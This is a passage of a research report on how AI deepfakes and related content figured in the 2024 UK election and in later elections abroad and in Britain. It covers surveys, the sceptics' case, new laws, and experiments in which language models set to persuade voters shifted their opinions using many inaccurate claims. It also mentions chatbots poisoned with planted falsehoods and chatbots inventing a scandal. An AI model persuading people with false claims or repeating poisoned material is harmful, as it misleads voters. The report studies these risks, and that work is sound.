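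Ofcom's figure of 57% is much lower, and it may better reflect how people felt about the campaign because Ofcom asked only about that. The Turing questionnaire also had no neutral or "don't know" option for concern, which would tend to raise the Turing figure. Despite the widespread concern, about 70% of the Turing respondents still trusted online audio and visual content at least somewhat.

### What could detect a change of vote

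Feed studies record the content platforms show an account, and surveys record what people think they encountered. Neither method can show whether a fake changed someone's vote. The feed studies used dummy accounts and fictional voters rather than real voters, and the Turing survey ended before polling day.

Ofcom's survey came closest to linking deepfakes to votes, since its final wave asked people both how they had voted and whether they had seen a deepfake. But even if those who had seen one voted differently, that might be because they were younger or spent more time online. In the survey, 55% of people said they rarely changed their minds on election topics, while 11% said they often did. This suggests that most voters were hard to persuade, but 11% would be more than enough to decide a close seat.

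To detect whether a deepfake changed people's votes, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they encountered it, and record their feeds to confirm that they had. None of these studies was designed to do that.

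## How the finding was used and whether it holds for later elections

When the September briefing came out, Carter led with the lack of evidence for any impact and wrote that the researchers had found "only" 16 viral cases. This was accurate, though a hurried reader could take it as proof that AI had made no difference. The CETaS count also gave a figure to sceptics who were already arguing that AI's effect on elections was exaggerated. Felix Simon, Keegan McBride and Sacha Altay, who research technology and the media, made that argument the same month in MIT Technology Review's *AI's impact on elections is being overblown*.

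In her chapter on the campaign, Margetts added reasons for AI's limited role that had little to do with deepfakes. All the main parties bought online adverts but targeted them crudely, partly because platforms had tightened their rules on political targeting. Better targeting might not have helped much. In experiments with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, messages tailored to a voter's characteristics were no more persuasive than the model's best general message. Her full title, "The AI election that wasn't – yet", left open the possibility that later elections would be different. The tools for mass propaganda already existed, and she did not assume that campaigners would leave them unused next time.

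Chadwick and Jennings (2024), in *Universities must lend their weight to combating AI disinformation*, complained that "Nothing to see here" had become a narrative as unhelpful as the earlier doom-mongering. They pointed to a foreign campaign on Facebook, exposed on the last weekend before the vote, that had aimed divisive and often racist material at British users, including fake images of asylum seekers massing at the coast. They also cited a Kremlin-backed network of fake news sites, which reporters exposed two days after the vote. They thought forecasters had worried about the wrong medium, since convincing video was still difficult to make and the foreign operations relied on text and still images.

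### Why Simon and Altay expected little effect

Simon and Altay published the fullest version of the sceptical argument, *Don't Panic Yet*, in July 2025. They argue mainly that mass persuasion rarely works, whoever or whatever produces the message. New content seldom overrides the party loyalties, social identities and experiences that voters bring to an election. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which the estimated average effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in American general elections was zero. In another experiment, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on how much people liked the candidates.

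In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay apply this to specific fears. If AI makes misinformation more plentiful, people still have only so much attention, and those who want false stories that suit their views can already find them. If AI makes fakes more realistic, that may not matter much either, because a crude edit or a real photograph with a false caption is usually good enough for people who like its message. People also judge a clip by who shares it, so they trust a blurry phone video broadcast by the BBC more than a sharp one posted by a stranger.

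The point about demand fits the British evidence well, since most of the fakes in the LSE researchers' feeds were crude and many were jokes. The point about persuasion is harder to apply to Britain, because American general elections are contests between two parties with unusually loyal voters, whereas Britain in 2024 had five or more parties competing for people who were willing to switch. An average effect of zero across an electorate can also hide an effect in a single constituency such as Ilford North. Stockwell argued in CETaS's evidence to Parliament in January 2025 that disinformation was more likely to affect local and regional elections, because voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

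### The harms CETaS still worried about

Stockwell still saw cause for concern, although the deepfakes had no measurable effect on the result. In his article for The Strategist, he reported spikes in online harassment of the people the fakes had targeted, and confusion among users about what was authentic. He later told MPs that some people doubted what they were seeing even after others had debunked a clip.

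The evidence for harassment is stronger than the evidence for lost trust. Abuse posted under a deepfake is visible, and it is harmful whether or not anyone changes their vote. Confused comments show that some people were unsure, but CETaS had no figure for how many and no earlier campaign to compare them with. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) quotes Babuta, the centre's director, who argued that fear of interference could be as damaging as the malicious content itself. If he is right, researchers will struggle to separate the harm done by fakes from the harm done by warnings about them.

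CETaS therefore had to ask for action without adding to the alarm. In the January evidence, Stockwell cautioned against negative speculation that could weaken confidence in election results, and gave examples of useful AI, such as software that helped fact-checkers decide which claims to check first. He then asked for three changes:

- The Ministry of Justice should review whether electoral law, most of it older than these tools, could deter AI-enabled deception.
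- The government's AI risk team should work with Ofcom and the Electoral Commission to find gaps in their powers.
- Parliament should amend the Elections Act 2022 so that digitally edited campaign adverts carry a record of how they were edited and by whom. The Act already required online campaign material to name its promoter, but not to disclose editing.

According to Gilbert + Tobin, the November report had proposed widening the offence of making false statements about a candidate's personal character to cover other falsehoods, such as those about a party's policies. This would be a much bigger step than labelling adverts, because courts would have to rule on the sort of claim that parties argue about every day. CETaS also wanted a committee of senior officials, like Canada's, that could warn the public about serious disinformation during a campaign. The threshold for a warning would be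 high, so that the warning itself did not sway the vote.

### The American comparison

In its November report, CETaS also tested whether Britain had seen unusually little viral AI disinformation. It found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes in the US presidential campaign than in elections earlier that year. Smears were the most common type. There were also bot networks with signs of Russian or Chinese involvement, false news sites, and invented endorsements from Taylor Swift and Martin Luther King. Some people claimed that Joe Biden's real televised address about leaving the race was a fake, citing the colour of his skin.

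CETaS commissioned data tracking of three of the most prominent deepfakes, which was more than it had done in Britain. One was a parody of Kamala Harris. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans who had shared misleading content before, and none looked like a bot. Its spread peaked after Elon Musk, who had publicly backed Donald Trump, reposted it. Another deepfake showed a Secret Service agent apparently smiling during the attempt to assassinate Trump. The ten accounts that did most to spread it included three news organisations and a fact-checker, all of which clearly reported that it was fake.

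This supports CETaS's view that influential people matter more than the software, and it gives journalists a reason not to link to a fake when they debunk it. Like the British study, it is weak evidence about the effect on votes, because tracking shows who shared a clip, not how its viewers voted. In one survey, 48% of Americans said that political deepfakes had influenced their choice, which almost certainly greatly overstates how many votes changed. Simon and Altay note that political adverts look much more effective when researchers ask people whether they were persuaded than when they measure the change.

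CETaS again found no measurable effect on the result of the US presidential election, but this conclusion is less secure than the one about the UK. Labour's lead was so large that deepfakes could hardly have changed who governed. Trump won Wisconsin by less than one percentage point, so a small effect could have mattered there.

### Claims of an effect elsewhere

Romania made the boldest official claim about AI in an election. In December 2024 its Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-digit support in most polls, won the first round. The court's reasons included the opaque use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign. CETaS had looked for this kind of gap between polls and votes in its May briefing. But the intelligence documents that the government declassified mostly described coordinated TikTok accounts and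 paid influencers, which is closer to astroturfing than to deepfakes. Nobody has shown how many votes either astroturfing or deepfakes changed.

The Dutch election of October 2025 is a milder case. Researchers there found little AI content, but some deepfake posts drew 23 times as much engagement as standard political content, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). They still judged the election fundamentally fair. The figure describes some of the most successful posts, so it is a poor guide to how a typical fake performed. People also engage with posts they find funny or outrageous, so high engagement doesn't necessarily mean they believed the fakes.

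The most worrying example came days before Ireland's presidential election on 24 October 2025, when a fake bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. In its May briefing, CETaS had listed false withdrawals among the likely threats to a British campaign. Connolly won with about 63% of first-preference votes, so the video did not change the result.

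The Irish video still shows a gap in CETaS's explanation for 2024, which relied on people mostly sharing fakes whose message they already agreed with. That explanation makes sense for smears, but a fake withdrawal announcement can convince a candidate's own supporters that voting is pointless without changing their opinion of her. In a close race, a convincing fake of this kind the day before the vote could do more damage than any of the known British clips.

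Stockwell's next analysis, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, published on 17 November 2025, also gave more weight to this kind of threat. It identified attempts to reduce turnout as one of the ways people had misused AI in that year's elections, along with financial scams and more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. It also described attacks that his 2024 count was not designed to find, in which people poison chatbots by planting false material for them to pick up and repeat to users.

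Politicians have also become more open about using the technology. Before the 2026 US midterms, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading his own old social media posts. The label "AI Generated" appeared in tiny letters in a corner (The American Prospect, 2026). Because the video showed a fabricated performance of real posts, a fact-checker would struggle to call it simply true or false.

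### Britain after 2024

By late 2025, British MPs were citing the 2024 finding mainly to say that things had changed. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of The Next Elections* describes a shift in concern from individual viral fakes to large volumes of synthetic content. The campaign group Reset Tech had found more than 150 YouTube channels, all created within a year, that promoted anti-Labour narratives and in some cases invented accusations. The channels had posted over 56,000 videos and received almost 1.2 billion views in 2025.

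That is an average of about 21,000 views per video. Many of the viewers may have been outside Britain, and the total doesn't separate fabrications from ordinary hostile commentary. But if most of the videos drew about that many views, few would count as viral. A count of viral fakes like the one CETaS made in 2024 could stay low even if the amount of fake material grew enormously.

Marianna Spring described the same problem to MPs on the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee in May 2026 (*Oral evidence*, 2026). She had traced AI videos about British life to creators in Sri Lanka, Vietnam and the Maldives, some of whom only wanted clicks. Some viewers commented that they knew a video was AI but agreed with it. Others told her that misleading content about the decline of British cities had affected how they voted in that month's local elections. These accounts are anecdotal, and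 people are poor judges of what changed their minds. But the accounts concern months of exposure, which neither CETaS nor the feed studies examined.

At the same hearing, the MP Lewis Cocking asked Stockwell whether the share of voters who recalled a deepfake had risen since 2024, perhaps to 12%. Stockwell had no later figure. The closest comes from a poll that the think tank Demos commissioned from Opinium, which questioned 2,005 UK adults online between 30 April and 6 May, just before polling day (*AI, elections and online misinformation*, Opinium, 2026). *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) reports that 30% had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated content about a candidate or politician in the run-up to the vote.

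Demos's 30% can't be compared with the 2024 figures to show a trend, because the questions were too different. The Demos question covered about a month, included labelled jokes and campaign images, and had no correction for false memories. The 30% would look like a small rise from Ofcom's 27%, a fivefold rise from the Turing survey's 5.7%, or a fall from the 34% who told the Turing team that they had ever seen a deepfake of a politician. Measuring a trend would require repeating one of the 2024 questions word for word.

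The Electoral Commission's pilot of deepfake detection during the May 2026 elections produced very different figures. Stockwell told MPs that it had analysed 900,000 posts and found ten concerning examples, or one in 90,000. The Commission was looking for material that might damage the election process or mislead people about how to vote, so a joke about a party leader would not count. A single post can also reach many people. The pilot suggests that the most dangerous fakes were still rare, provided that the detection software caught most of them.

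Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) describes a fake image of the Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin and an invented video of voters in the street. An independent candidate in Glasgow posted AI videos, labelled "illustrative", of himself meeting voters and speaking at rallies that never happened. The Scottish National Party edited a real photograph of its leader so clumsily that people suspected it was fake. Yet Full Fact's biggest investigation of the campaign was about misleading bar charts in leaflets, a problem it has written about for more than a decade. This mixture of old and new is close to what CETaS found in 2024.

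Small effects mattered more in these elections than in a national landslide. Byline Times (2026) reported that nine council wards were decided by a single vote. A fake or a misleading bar chart seen by a few hundred local people could change the result in such a ward.

Full Fact's annual report, *A system under strain* (2026), adds some evidence on trust. YouGov polled UK adults for the report in late March and found that 80% were concerned about political misinformation. Of those, 42% said it had affected their confidence that elections are free and fair, and 27% (about 22% of all adults) said it had affected their likelihood of voting. This is consistent with CETaS's warning about slow damage. But the question covered misinformation of every kind, and people who say they are less likely to vote may have other reasons for not voting.

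### Persuasion by chatbot

The 2024 count covered content that people came across in public, not private conversations with chatbots, which more voters now use to find out about politics. In the Demos poll, one in five people had used an AI service for information about the 2026 elections. LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) also reports growing use, based on a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults.

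One risk is that AI services give voters wrong information. Demos tested several on a single day before the Scottish election and found factual mistakes in more than a third of the answers. ChatGPT got the date of the election wrong by over two months, and a companion chatbot called Replika described an expenses scandal that never happened.

Deliberate persuasion is a separate risk, and the experimental evidence on it is much better than that on deepfakes. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and control groups let the researchers separate the effect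 of the persuasion from other changes.

A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted opinion 41% more than reading a short message from the same model. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The setup that the researchers optimised for persuasion moved people by about 16 points on average. It did so by making many factual claims, roughly 30% of which were inaccurate.

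The result supports Simon and Altay on personalisation but counts against their broader claim that persuasion is always difficult. Their other obstacle, getting people's attention, remains, because the participants had agreed to take part, while a campaign would have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. The experiments also measured opinions on issues, and a person can change their mind about one policy and still vote for the same party. Nobody has shown that a chatbot was set up to persuade voters in a British election. But a low count of viral deepfakes is no reason to worry less about persuasion by chatbots, and Margetts, who had written about the AI election that wasn't, was among the researchers who studied it.

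### The response in law

The government's main electoral reform bill is the Representation of the People Bill, which would also lower the voting age to 16. Ministers introduced it on 12 February 2026. It passed its final stage in the Commons on 2 September and went to the Lords the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). Peers then tabled amendments for the committee stage, where the Lords examine a bill clause by clause.

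Full Fact wanted the Bill to include rules on deepfakes, more transparency in political advertising and stronger powers for the Electoral Commission. Ministers have refused to ban AI deepfakes of politicians. Mortimer (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, that the government's reason was the lack of a failsafe way to tell whether AI made something.

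The Streeting audio shows that the difficulty is real, since Full Fact could not establish how it was made. A law against knowingly faking a candidate's words would avoid this difficulty, because it would apply whether the forger used AI, an editing program or an impressionist. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the recording was false and that the person who posted it knew this, which would be slow during a campaign.

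A warning system could act faster. Phoebe Arnold of Full Fact recommended Canada's system to MPs, although she did not think the Canadians had ever used it. In Britain, seven government departments share responsibility for dealing with disinformation. When Full Fact used freedom of information requests to ask two of them which bodies made the decisions, neither would confirm or deny anything.

CETaS asked for access to platform data. That access would do the most to settle the question its count of deepfakes left open, because researchers could see how many people in a constituency had watched a fake before they voted. In 2026 Full Fact was still urging ministers to use the Data (Use and Access) Act to provide it.
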